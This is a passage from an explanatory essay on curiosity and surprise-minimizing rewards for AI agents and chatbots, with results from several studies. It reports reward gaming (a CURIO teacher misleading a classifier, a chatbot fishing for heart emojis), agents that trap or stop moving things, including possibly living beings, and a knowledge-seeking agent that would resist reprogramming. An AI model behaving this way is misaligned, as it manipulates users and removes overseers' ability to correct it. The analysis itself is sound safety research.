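Other tests came close to giving the agent a delusion box. In a three-dimensional maze, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. In a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car must build up speed to climb out of a valley, one action froze the car and showed the agent random numbers. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and measured the share that each agent visited. These are the results for four of the seven methods they compared:

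| What earns the reward | Visited without noise | Visited with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in predictions (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Prediction error minus predicted noise (Mavor-Parker and colleagues) | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Prediction error on features linked to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The second method trains several models on the same data and sends the agent where their predictions differ. Once well trained, the models should all predict the same average picture for pure static, so the method should stop sending the agent there.

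The improvement reward lost the least when noise was available, but its lead over the disagreement method is uncertain because the test used only five runs per method and the improvement agent's results varied by 14.6 percentage points around the average. Four other methods explored more when there was no noise. In the maze, the improvement reward came first in both noisy versions and visited 7.6% more places than the next-best method, averaged over all versions. Noise therefore still hurts these agents, though much less than it hurt the earlier methods.

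Penalizing noise can also make an agent avoid a noisy place that leads to an informative one. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a penalty for irreducible noise that disappears when the agent can expect to learn enough in the next few steps.

None of these fixes limits what an agent may do to obtain information. They steer the agent away from random noise and toward things that are hard to predict but learnable, and people are a good example.

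### Would a curious AI be safe?

In 2023 Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety strategy for his new company, xAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes his argument that a "maximally curious" AI, one trying to understand the universe, would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He compared Earth with Mars, which he considers far less interesting. Musk preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and he worried that an AI taught a set of values might flip to the opposite ones.

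The theory gives this argument some support. A knowledge-seeker that plans far ahead has a reason not to destroy something it can still learn from, and the agent designed by Orseau and colleagues avoids situations it can never leave. But an agent that values people only as a source of information has no reason to treat them well, or to keep them once it could learn more by using the same resources differently.

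Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies seldom benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than human flourishing, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also lose interest. Alexander points out that scientists have raised colonies of happy rats to see what would happen, then gone back to harsher experiments.

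An invented example shows how the information-gain formula leads to the same result. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the people of a town will shop as usual next week, but has no idea whether they would share food or hoard it in a famine. Watching an ordinary week can teach it at most 0.08 bits, while causing a famine can teach it up to 1 bit, about twelve times as much. The harm does not reduce the reward. Once the agent has its answer, a second famine of the same kind brings no reward, so it needs a new experiment to get more.

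Alexander predicts that a curious superintelligence would scan everyone, dispose of the originals and study simulations. This makes sense for a machine with limited computing power, which can learn from running a simulation. The idealized knowledge-seeker could already work out everything a known program would do, so it would learn nothing from simulating people it fully understood. To learn about anyone else, it would have to observe or experiment on them.

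Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and several different goals could produce such behaviour. Some of his examples closely match the reward formulas. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might destroy the solar system, because it could be certain of every fact about empty space. An agent rewarded for certainty behaves this way when it can control its target. An AI that was curious only about existing things might ban people from having children, because children would complicate matters. One drawn to complexity, as information theory defines it, might replace people with random noise, which is the noisy-television problem on a much larger scale. In theory, an information-gain reward avoids the attraction to noise, but if Alexander is right, training may not produce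 an agent that pursues the intended goal.

Musk's plan was later criticized, under the name "truth-seeking" AI, in an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superhuman AI. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well supported. Musk described Grok as "too eager to please and be manipulated". The episode supports Alexander's point that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they have in mind. It is weaker evidence about curiosity as a goal, because it involved a written instruction and not a reward for learning. The supplement also argues that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, since "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient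 use of resources" for finding truths.

*maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also calls the proposal harmful. It distinguishes wanting truth as a means from wanting it as an end. If an AI is curious only because knowledge is useful, its safety depends on what it wants the knowledge for.

Guidance from someone who knows the dangers can make an agent's exploration safer. Aslanides explains that in an unknown world with traps, an agent can be sure of eventually acting optimally only if it explores so boldly that it falls into them. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, 2020) describes an agent called Mentee that learns with a mentor and is more likely to explore when it expects to gain more information. In a simple environment where some mistakes are permanent, Mentee outperformed both its mentor and earlier agents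 built to become optimal. It still depends on its mentor to know which experiments are harmful.

Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could tell it to be curious, then tell it to stop if it started dissecting people. An AI that cared only about curiosity would have no reason to obey, and Ring and Orseau's work suggests that it might even resist. When they allow the world to rewrite the agent's code, the knowledge-seeker still avoids deceiving itself with the delusion box. But it also has to stop others from changing its code, because a changed agent might no longer choose its actions intelligently. Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI, since it behaves as its designers intended. However, its reason for protecting its code would also lead it to try to stop those designers from reprogramming it, even if they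 only wanted to end a harmful experiment.

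## Agents that make their surroundings hold still

An agent with a delusion box can make its inputs predictable by falsifying them. Without one, it can get equally predictable inputs by staying where nothing happens or by stopping whatever moves.

### Surprise and the dark room

A novelty reward increases with the *surprise* of each observation, which is −log₂ of the probability the agent gave it beforehand. *Surprise minimization* instead rewards the agent for observing what it expected.

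The idea comes from neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, according to which living things survive by keeping their sensations within the range they expect. Critics asked why animals don't just find a dark, quiet room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate this objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher.

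Friston, the physicist, answers that surprise depends on what the agent expects. Suppose an animal expects light 90% of the time and darkness 10%. In a place that matches those expectations, its average surprise is 0.47 bits per glance. In a dark room, its surprise is 3.32 bits per glance even though nothing changes, so the animal should leave. Species that evolved to live in caves expect darkness, so it doesn't surprise them.

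Thornton, the information theorist, objects that this answer may make the theory vacuous. If theorists can credit an animal with any expectations they like, whatever it does counts as minimizing surprise. If they credit it with none, the theory predicts that it will hide. Friston and colleagues do not fully resolve the objection. Friston accepts that the principle is a tautology and compares it to natural selection, in which the fit are those that survive.

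Sun and Firestone revived the objection in 2020. Seth, Millidge and colleagues replied in *Curious Inferences* that an agent trying to avoid surprise over a long future should start by learning about the world. Their agent scores plans by *expected free energy*, which counts expected information gain in a plan's favour, so it leaves the dark room to explore even if this brings more surprises for a while. Sun and Firestone had argued that some things that draw people out, such as roller coasters and poetry, do not reduce surprise later. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain these in detail, and describe the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses rather than a testable hypothesis itself.

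Friston's answer relies on expectations supplied by evolution. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* points out that a reward without built-in preferences has no equivalent. Learning can also weaken these expectations. Suppose the animal in the example updates its expectations after each glance and gives its starting beliefs the weight of ten glances. After 90 glances in the dark, it expects darkness 91% of the time, and another dark glance produces only 0.14 bits of surprise. Over the first hundred glances, the dark room produces 42 bits of surprise in total, compared with at least 47 in the livelier place. An animal that planned a hundred glances ahead and wanted only to avoid surprise would therefore choose the dark room after all.

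### Changing the world to fit expectations

Animals also alter their surroundings to suit themselves, which biologists call *niche construction*. Earthworms, for example, change the structure and chemistry of the soil they live in. Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues (2018), in *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems*, explain such behaviour with the free-energy principle. In words, their central quantity is

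free energy = surprise + error in the agent's beliefs

The error measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from those that Bayes' rule would give. Better reasoning reduces the error, but if the agent's model is held fixed, only action can reduce the surprise.

An agent can come to fit its world better by learning, as a malleable agent does in a rigid world, or by changing the world to match its expectations, as a rigid agent does in a malleable one. Bruineberg and colleagues are most interested in cases between these extremes, such as the "desire path" that forms when people cut across the corner of a park. The first walkers leave a faint trail, which attracts more walkers and becomes clearer. In the paper's simulations, an agent learned a route to a set location, and in some of them its movements also changed the environment. The pattern that agent and environment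 settled into depended on how readily each changed.

### Surprise minimization as a reward

*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) turned surprise minimization into a reward for reinforcement learning. The agent fits a simple statistical model to the states it has visited in the current episode. Its reward for reaching each new state is the logarithm of the probability the model gave that state. The agent also sees the model's current parameters, so it can learn to accept some surprise now if that will make later states more familiar.

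This reward depends on familiarity, which is a stricter requirement than predictability. An agent rewarded for prediction can earn full reward by watching a lamp that switches on and off every second, because it can always predict what comes next. A SMiRL model that records only how often the lamp is on gives each state a probability of 1/2, so the agent loses 1 bit of reward each time it looks. The SMiRL agent would earn more by jamming the switch so that the lamp stops changing.

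Berseth and colleagues avoided the dark-room problem mainly by choosing "unstable" environments, where disruptive events happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, new blocks keep falling, so the SMiRL agent can keep the board looking familiar only by clearing rows. After training, it played almost perfectly without losing and matched an agent trained on the game's real objective. Agents with novelty rewards built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. When it controlled a simulated humanoid sliding toward a cliff, it braced itself at the edge, while novelty rewards led the humanoid to jump off.

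Most Atari games are stable in this sense, and the researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on them. In a maze where enemies chased the agent and a safe room lay beyond doors that moved between episodes, SMiRL alone did not explore enough to reach the room. With an added exploration bonus, the agent learned to search for the doors, which led to more surprise early on but much less later.

In another test, the researchers initialized the agent's model with a picture of the Tetris board they wanted, such as a checkerboard pattern. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the picture. Its expectation served as a goal, much as in Friston's answer to the dark-room problem.

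### Watching particles or stopping them

An agent that sees only part of its world can avoid surprises by looking elsewhere. Rhinehart and colleagues built a small world to test whether a different reward would make such an agent take control instead. The world has two rooms, one empty and one where two particles bounce around. The agent sees only the squares around it and can permanently stop a particle within view by "tagging" it.

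The agent learns a model that turns its camera images into beliefs about the world, including the parts it cannot currently see. It has no reason to chase particles if its model does not represent them, so a second, exploratory policy seeks out situations that the model handles badly and collects data from them. The researchers then compared several rewards, with no task reward in any of them. Three produced strikingly different behaviour:

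- SMiRL, applied to the camera images, often led the agent to hide in the empty room, where every image looks much the same.
- An information-gain reward led the agent to find the particles and watch them without stopping them.
- The paper's own reward, IC2, led the agent to find the particles and stop them. It rewards beliefs that stay close to their average over the episode so far.

The researchers also tried a certainty reward, a reward for familiar beliefs (SMiRL applied to the agent's beliefs instead of its images), and the sum of the familiarity and information-gain rewards. They tested all of these in two more environments. In one, the agent could capture a bouncing box by freezing it or by trapping it against a wall. In the other, taken from Doom, it could shoot approaching monsters. For each method, the table gives averages over 150 test runs from three separately trained agents.

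| Reward | Particles stopped | Particles in view | Time box was captured | Monsters killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IC2 | 95% | 66% | 73% | 28.2 |
| Familiar beliefs plus information gain | 92% | 94% | 84% | 0.0 |
| Familiar beliefs | 50% | 46% | 39% | 10.0 |
| Certainty | 6% | 1% | 29% | 7.2 |
| Information gain | 0% | 55% | 57% | 0.2 |
| SMiRL on images | 25% | 27% | 46% | 7.6 |
| None (random actions) | 61% | 28% | 54% | 14.2 |
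| None (expert with extra information) | 98% | 91% | 95% | 28.0 |

Random actions stopped 61% of the particles, because the world is only five squares wide and an agent acting at random will sometimes tag a nearby particle. The agent rewarded for information gain had particles in view more than half the time but stopped none, so it had learned to leave them alone. In a larger version with five particles, IC2 stopped 58%, random actions stopped 27%, and the information-gain agent stopped 26%.

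The same contrast appeared in Doom. The IC2 agent killed as many monsters as the expert. The information-gain agent turned until a monster was close, then swung the camera back and forth to keep it in view. A live monster moves unpredictably, so the agent gains new information each time it looks, but it would learn nothing more once the monster was dead.

When information gain was added to the familiarity reward, the agent in the box environment tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, so the box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent left the box some room to move because this earned it more information gain.

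### When certainty and information gain come apart

Rhinehart and colleagues claim that minimizing belief entropy is equivalent to maximizing information gain. This holds when the agent only chooses where to point its camera, but not when it can tag particles, because tagging changes how uncertain the agent is *before* it looks.

Suppose a particle jumps to one of four squares at every step, each equally likely. An agent that watches it for 100 steps always knows where it is and gains 2 bits per step, or 200 in all. An agent that tags it at the start also always knows where it is, but gains nothing after that. Both agents earn the same certainty reward, but the one that watches earns a much larger information-gain reward.

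If there is a second particle that the agent cannot see at the same time as the first, the agent loses track of one while it watches the other. Tagging both removes this uncertainty permanently, so a reward for certainty now favours stopping them. A reward for information gain still favours leaving at least one moving.

IC2 is meant to go further and stop even predictable movement. Its stated aim is to minimize the entropy of the states that the agent believes the world has passed through. If we average the agent's beliefs over an episode, the definition of entropy gives

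entropy of the average belief = average entropy of the beliefs + average distance of each belief from the average

where "distance" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Suppose a particle circles the same four squares in a fixed order. Once the agent knows the pattern, it is certain of the particle's position at every step, and a certainty reward gives it no reason to interfere. But the particle spends a quarter of its time on each square, so the average belief has an entropy of 2 bits. The agent can bring this to zero only by stopping the particle. The paper's own illustration is a goat that wanders out of view. An agent that minimizes this entropy over a long period would find the goat and then build a fence around it.

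IC2, the reward that the researchers used, relies on a running average and penalizes only the distance term of this sum. They dropped the uncertainty penalty to encourage exploration. In theory, this brings back the dark-room problem, because an agent that stayed equally ignorant of the particles throughout would have unchanging beliefs and incur no penalty. In the two-room world, however, the trained agents stopped nearly every particle.

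In theory, the certainty reward should have favoured stopping both particles, but the agent stopped only 6% of them and almost never had one in view. It also did worse than random actions in the other two environments. One possible reason is that the reward depends on the certainty of a learned model, which may lose track of things the agent cannot see. An agent could then become "certain" by looking away. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding unchanging beliefs can lead an agent to freeze its surroundings, but not that a certainty reward alone will do so.

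### When the moving thing is a person

Rhinehart and colleagues count stopped particles and captured boxes as successes because they want an agent that learns to control its environment without instructions. If the particles were people, the same figures would measure harm. The researchers warn that several robots rewarded this way might learn to trap or disable one another, since each is a source of uncertainty to the rest. Without safeguards, they add, an agent might also "trap or destroy" living things, unless it judged that cooperating with them would avoid more uncertainty.

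A reward can favour more predictable people without anyone being trapped. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, added the SMiRL reward to a program that sets hourly electricity prices for simulated office workers. The program's main task is to cut energy costs by getting the workers to use less power when it is expensive. Its state is their energy use over the day, so the added reward is higher when their habits stay the same. The paper states that minimizing the agent's surprise is equivalent to minimizing "peoples' change in energy usage across days".

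With the added reward, the program reached its best energy results after roughly 50,000 training steps instead of 110,000, and the workers' energy use was steadier throughout. Both versions ended up equally good at saving money. Arnold and colleagues got the best results by giving the SMiRL reward a weight of 0.12, while weights of 0.25 or more made the program perform worse than it did without the reward.

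The program achieved this steadiness by concentrating the workers' electricity use right up against the expensive period. The researchers acknowledge that these peaks would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. They see the method as adjusting people's habits within a stable system instead of making them cope with an unstable one, and steady prices may well be easier to live with. But neither part of the reward measures how inconvenient the new routine is. The workers were also simulated, so the study provides little evidence of how real people would respond.

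*Active Inference and Human-Computer Interaction* (Murray-Smith, Williamson and Stein, 2024) applies *active inference*, the branch of free-energy theory that deals with action, to people using computers. It models a person and a computer as each other's environment, with each acting to minimize its own surprise. The computer can reduce its surprise by learning what the person wants, or by changing the display so that the person does what it predicts. Its *preference prior*, a distribution over the states it prefers, influences which it does. The paper is purely theoretical and proposes that such systems could adapt to their users' needs.

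More recent work builds agents of this kind, usually with simulated partners. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) describes a go-between program that queries a simulated person to infer which target the person has in mind for the arm. As long as its questions cannot change the target, the program can become certain only by learning what the target is.

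Other people's behaviour is easier to influence. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), an agent plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Noise sometimes changes a player's intended move, so the agent has to infer what its opponent meant to do. It also learns how the opponent reacts to earlier moves, and has a reason to do so because its objective rewards information. The objective also rewards outcomes the agent prefers, so once it knows how the opponent reacts, it has a reason to choose moves that bring about the reactions it wants.

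An objective can also shift an agent from learning to control without specifying preferred outcomes. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation* combines a reward for information gain about how the world works with a penalty for irreducible noise. Once there is nothing left to learn, only the penalty affects the agent's behavior, so it starts to minimize surprise. The paper presents this shift as an advantage because the same reward can suit both quiet and chaotic environments.

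Suppose an agent with this objective serves someone who picks noodles on 70% of evenings and curry on the rest, with no further pattern. Once the agent has learned this habit, 0.88 bits of uncertainty remain about each evening's choice. The agent can't reduce that uncertainty by asking more questions about the habit, but it could cut it to 0.29 bits by persuading the person to have noodles on 95% of evenings.

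## Chatbots rewarded for knowing their user

A chatbot can give better lessons or advice if it knows what kind of person it is talking to, but standard training does little to reward finding out. A reward model typically scores the whole conversation once, at the end, so a useful question near the start gets no separate reward. Wan and colleagues tried to fix this with CURIO, which adds a reward after each turn based on how well the conversation so far reveals the user's type. Their experiments produced the teacher that pushed hands-on activities on students who had asked for stories. They trained teachers with several reward formulas, so their results also show which ones led to this behaviour.

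### How CURIO scores a turn

Training involves four language models. The first is the chatbot in training, and the second plays the user. The third reads the finished conversation and gives the main reward. The fourth is a classifier that uses the conversation so far to estimate how likely the user is to be of each type. The researchers created the users, so they know each one's true type, but the chatbot is not given this information.

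For the teaching task, Wan and colleagues used Education Dialogue, a dataset of lessons in which a teacher explains a topic to a student. Some students prefer stories and others prefer hands-on activities. Each student's preference stays fixed for the whole conversation, so the teacher can discover it but not change it.

The extra reward can use any of three measures of the classifier's output. *Accuracy* is the probability that the classifier gives to the student's true type, and *log accuracy* is the logarithm of that probability. The third measure, the entropy of the classifier's estimate, ignores the true type. Suppose the classifier starts at even odds, and a single turn makes it 90% sure of one style. The teacher then earns:

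| What the reward measures | Classifier is 90% sure of the right style | Classifier is 90% sure of the wrong style |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in accuracy | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| Rise in log accuracy (bits) | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| Drop in entropy (bits) | +0.53 | +0.53 |

Accuracy and log accuracy therefore give grounded rewards, while entropy gives a confidence-only reward.

A designer can also reward the level of each measure instead of its change. Suppose accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the first turn and stays there. A teacher rewarded for the level earns 0.9 every turn, so a ten-turn lesson earns twice as much as a five-turn one. If the reward is for the change, the teacher earns 0.4 once, however long the lesson lasts. In the experiments, rewarding the level led to longer conversations.

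### Better tailored, but not always better

The researchers had Gemini, Google's language model, read pairs of conversations from the trained teachers and judge which teacher had adapted better to the student's true preference and which conversation was better overall. In the July 2025 revision of the paper, the teacher rewarded for rises in log accuracy beat one trained on the main reward alone in 76% of comparisons on personalization and 54% on quality. The teacher rewarded for rises in plain accuracy won 57% of comparisons on personalization but only 28% on quality.

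Both rewards are grounded, meaning that the classifier is checked against the truth, but a teacher can still make a student's style easy to recognize without explaining the topic well, for instance by bringing the style up at every turn. The rewards also differ in how much they increase when the classifier is already nearly certain. Under plain accuracy, raising the probability of the true style from 1% to 11% adds as much reward as raising it from 89% to 99%. Under log accuracy, the first change adds more than twenty times as much as the second. A teacher trained on log accuracy therefore has less to gain from dwelling on a style that is already clear, which may be why its lessons were better.

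The method worked best where personalization was the whole task. Wan and colleagues also trained a health adviser to question a simulated user and then recommend an exercise strategy, with the main reward depending on whether the strategy suited that user. The model succeeded 54% of the time before reinforcement learning, 68.5% after training on the main reward alone, and up to 87.5% with CURIO. The researchers suspect that training on the main reward alone led the model to memorize links between superficial details and strategies, while CURIO taught it to ask questions that distinguish one type of user from another.

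### Confident and wrong

Teachers trained on the entropy rewards failed in a different way, doing very well with one type of student and badly with the other. Wan and colleagues' results for each type show this "controlling behavior" both when the reward was based on the level of entropy and when it was based on the drop in entropy. In one conversation from the version that rewarded the drop, the teacher wrote the student's lines as well as its own.

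An invented example shows why misleading the classifier is rewarded. Suppose every student states their true preference once, and the classifier treats that statement as four-to-one evidence. The classifier also assumes that teachers adapt to their students, so it treats each activity the teacher proposes as nine-to-one evidence that the student prefers that style. If a student asks for stories and the teacher proposes hands-on activities twice, the classifier's odds are 9 × 9 ÷ 4, about 20 to 1, in favour of the wrong style.

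The table compares three teachers, averaged over equal numbers of both types of student.

| What the teacher does | Classifier's remaining uncertainty (bits) | Probability given to the true style |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentions style | 0.72 | 80% |
| Proposes hands-on activities twice to everyone | 0.15 | 52% |
| Proposes what the student asked for, twice | 0.03 | 99.7% |

The teacher that listens gets the highest entropy reward, but the one that ignores its students comes within 0.12 bits. If both make two more proposals, the gap shrinks to less than 0.01 bits. Treating every student alike is also easier to learn, because the teacher does not have to use what the student says. A teacher that happens to start training with hands-on lessons therefore gains almost no reward by changing its approach. Under the accuracy reward, the same two teachers are almost 50 percentage points apart.

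The second teacher would not be rewarded this way if the reward were computed from an exact Bayesian belief. This teacher proposes hands-on activities to everyone, so only the student's request would change the belief, not the teacher's proposals. To reproduce this, the classifier would need an accurate model of the teacher, updated as training changed the teacher's habits, which a fixed classifier does not have.

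A short formula shows what grounding adds. Let p be the probabilities that the evidence really supports, and b the probabilities that the classifier reports. On average,

log accuracy = −(entropy of p) − (distance of b from p)

where "distance" again means the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose the evidence makes it 80% likely that a student prefers stories, but the classifier is 95% sure of hands-on activities. Judged by its own output, the classifier has only 0.29 bits of uncertainty left. Its average log accuracy, however, is −3.47 bits. Real uncertainty accounts for 0.72 bits of that and the classifier's error for the other 2.75. A confidence-only reward leaves out the error, so the teacher loses nothing by increasing it.

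### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Rewarding changes instead of levels has a theoretical justification as well as a practical one. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, that designers can add a certain kind of extra reward without changing which behaviour is best. The designer assigns each state a number Φ, called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from one state to the next is

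γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. They also showed that any other kind of extra reward can make a worse behaviour optimal in some tasks. This is potential-based shaping, the standard fix for agents that collect progress rewards by running in circles.

The proof relies on a telescoping sum of potentials. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what this means for a task that stops after N steps:

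total with shaping = total without shaping + γᴺΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

The agent's actions can affect the last potential but not the first. In Grześ's example, an agent must choose between two exits. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.9, the agent receives 109 for taking the first exit and 900 for taking the second, so it chooses the second. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends solves this problem.

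Because conversations end, the final value of the potential also matters. Suppose the potential is the negative of the classifier's entropy, which falls from 1 bit to 0.15 during a lesson, and there is no discounting. The teacher receives 0.85 bits of shaping reward in total, which amounts to a reward for the classifier's certainty at the end. If the designer sets the final potential to zero, the total is 1 bit for every conversation, and misleading the classifier brings no overall gain. The shaping can still speed up learning by giving the teacher feedback sooner.

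This proof still holds with a fixed classifier. The classifier's output depends only on the student's type and the conversation so far, and if these make up the state, any function of them can serve as a potential. But a fixed classifier weakens the reason to expect the shaping to help. The reward at each turn encourages learning when the belief about a fixed type is exact, because the teacher can then expect to reduce entropy only by bringing out real evidence. With a fixed classifier, the reward also encourages misleading lessons. The theorem only establishes which behaviour is best in the end, and training may settle on something else.

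Lidayan and colleagues also prove that if a potential depends on everything an agent has experienced during training, is bounded, and never falls, then no learning algorithm can settle on behaviour that maximizes the combined reward at the expense of the real one. The number of different places an agent has visited is one such potential, if there are finitely many places. A classifier's confidence does not qualify, because it falls back to its starting level with each new student.

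Designers can also convert an existing curiosity bonus into a safer form. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes using the agent's expected future bonus as the potential. This preserves the best behaviour in tasks with separate episodes.

These guarantees cannot make up for a main reward that leaves out what the user wants. In the teaching task, the main reward did not account for the student's preferred style. Wan and colleagues use this to explain why a teacher trained without any curiosity reward adopted a style it called "role-playing video", which earned a high score but matched neither type of student. If giving everyone hands-on lessons is optimal under the main reward, it will still be optimal after shaping that preserves the optimum.

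The main reward therefore helps explain why nothing stopped the controlling teacher, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers with grounded rewards had the same main reward and adapted better to their students. The entropy formula also contributed by rewarding the teacher for the classifier's mistakes. Training the entropy versions with a main reward that depended on the student's style would show how much the main reward and the formula each contributed.

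### Training language models to be confident

Other researchers have deliberately rewarded language models for confidence, with better results. In ordinary reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model is rewarded when its answer matches a known solution. In 2025 several groups removed the known solutions and rewarded the model for being confident in its own output. These rewards are also for certainty, but the certainty is about what the model itself will write, and there is no user to influence.

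Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a fairly small mathematics model, in this way. With 16 sampled answers per question and only 10 or 20 training steps, accuracy rose by 21.2% on the MATH500 test, 13.4% on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and 9.7% on another competition set. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure they call self-certainty as the only reward. On mathematical benchmarks, their method matched a standard one that had access to correct solutions, and it generalized better to writing code.

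*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports similar success from minimizing entropy, and points out that exploration methods usually do the reverse.

A model can become more accurate without learning any new mathematics. Suppose that on each question it gives its favourite answer 60% of the time and one other answer 40% of the time. The favourite is correct on seven questions in ten, and the other answer is correct on the remaining three, so a single sampled answer is right 54% of the time. Rewarding confidence pushes the model to give its favourite every time, which raises accuracy to 70%. But on the questions where the favourite is wrong, accuracy falls from 40% to zero while confidence rises to 100%.

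The method therefore depends on the answers the model is most confident in usually being right. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), in which a model also writes its own practice questions, says that several studies found pretrained models calibrated well enough for this. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) says that this whole family of rewards relies on the same assumption, that higher confidence goes with correctness.

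Training can weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy, because it raises confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. *DE-Venus* (2026), a training framework that supports several confidence rewards, warns that an overconfident model "may reinforce its own errors". It therefore adds methods for refining the reward signal during training.

The success of these methods does not make a confidence-only reward safe for a chatbot that models its user. A model's top answer to a mathematics problem may be right more often than not because the model has already learned some mathematics. But the controlling teacher's top guess was that the student preferred hands-on activities, whatever the student actually wanted, so more confidence could not make it right about students who preferred stories.

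### Rewarding useful questions

Recent systems that learn to ask clarifying questions mostly tie their rewards to a correct answer. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, a simulated user who knows the intended meaning of the request answers the model's questions. A separate, frozen model then measures how much each reply raises the probability of the correct final answer. The method also gives a bonus for choosing the right moment to ask, based on a label for whether the request was ambiguous.

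Without that bonus, a model rewarded only for what it learns from each question might ask about requests that were already clear. The final answer is scored too, by how many words it shares with a correct one.

The clarification model built by Deng and colleagues learns by comparing several possible questions at the same point in a conversation. The simulated customer answers each question, and training favours those that earn more reward than the others. This helps explain why the researchers needed a strict customer: if any generic question draws out the full goal, all the questions earn about the same reward, and the model learns very little from comparing them.

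The entropy measure in *CLAIM*, by contrast, is confidence-only. It pools the answers of several language models before and after each simulated reply, and the chosen questions then become training data. If a mistaken reply leads all the models to the same wrong answer, the question scores as well as one that led them to the right answer. Using several models reduces the influence of any one model's quirks, but it does not help if they share a mistake.

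*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) counts what the user reveals instead of measuring anyone's confidence. Each question earns reward for the pieces of information it draws out, up to a fixed limit, so that a single very productive question does not dominate training. A second part of the reward estimates how well the rest of the conversation will go. For a complete conversation, the formula is

how well the final answer covers what was needed − λ × number of turns

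where λ sets the cost of each turn. This discourages the padding that CURIO's level-based rewards produced. A question that reveals nothing scores worse than the average for that point in the conversation, because it wastes a turn.

These rewards depend on what the user reveals or whether the final answer is right, so a chatbot cannot gain much reward by misleading a classifier about the user. They offer less protection if the chatbot can talk the user into a simpler request before asking about it, which is like laying the coin heads up.

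### What simulated users leave out

In Wan and colleagues' experiments, language models played the students, classified them and judged the finished lessons. If these models share a flaw, such as counting every mention of a style as a sign of good teaching, they may all treat the same bad lesson as good. Real learners also vary more than two fixed types can capture, and they can get bored, object or leave.

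Because the simulated students have fixed types, the experiment cannot test the most troubling possibility, that a chatbot might change what a person wants. If a simulated student began asking for hands-on activities after the chatbot had promoted them at length, the researchers could not easily tell whether the student had been persuaded or had drifted out of character, as language models often do. Either way, the result would be weak evidence of what a human student would want a week later.

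Simulation does have the advantage of supplying a true label for every student, which a grounded reward needs. Real users don't come with such labels, so a company training on real conversations would have to rely on what users say and do, and the chatbot may already have influenced their replies.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot on one such signal. Meta trained a model to predict when users would respond to a message with a heart emoji, and used its predictions as a reward alongside helpfulness and safety. This rewards approval rather than information about the user, but it shows what a trial with real people can measure. Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of the chatbot, each of which received at least a million prompts. Compared with the version without the heart reward, a small weight on hearts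 increased heart reactions by 9.7% and a larger one by 28%.

The chatbot became more cheerful, but its helpfulness and safety scores fell. When the researchers trained it too hard on the heart reward, it began ending its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart as they say goodbye, so these phrases prompted the reaction without better answers. In the trial, the researchers counted these reactions but did not measure whether talking to the chatbot changed what people wanted from it.

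## Recommenders and forecasts that shape the people they predict

Recommender systems choose which videos, posts or products to show each user. Their usual reward is engagement, such as clicks or viewing time, rather than information about the user. But a recommender that can predict what someone will click on can get more clicks, so it may have an incentive to make people more predictable.

### Russell's claim

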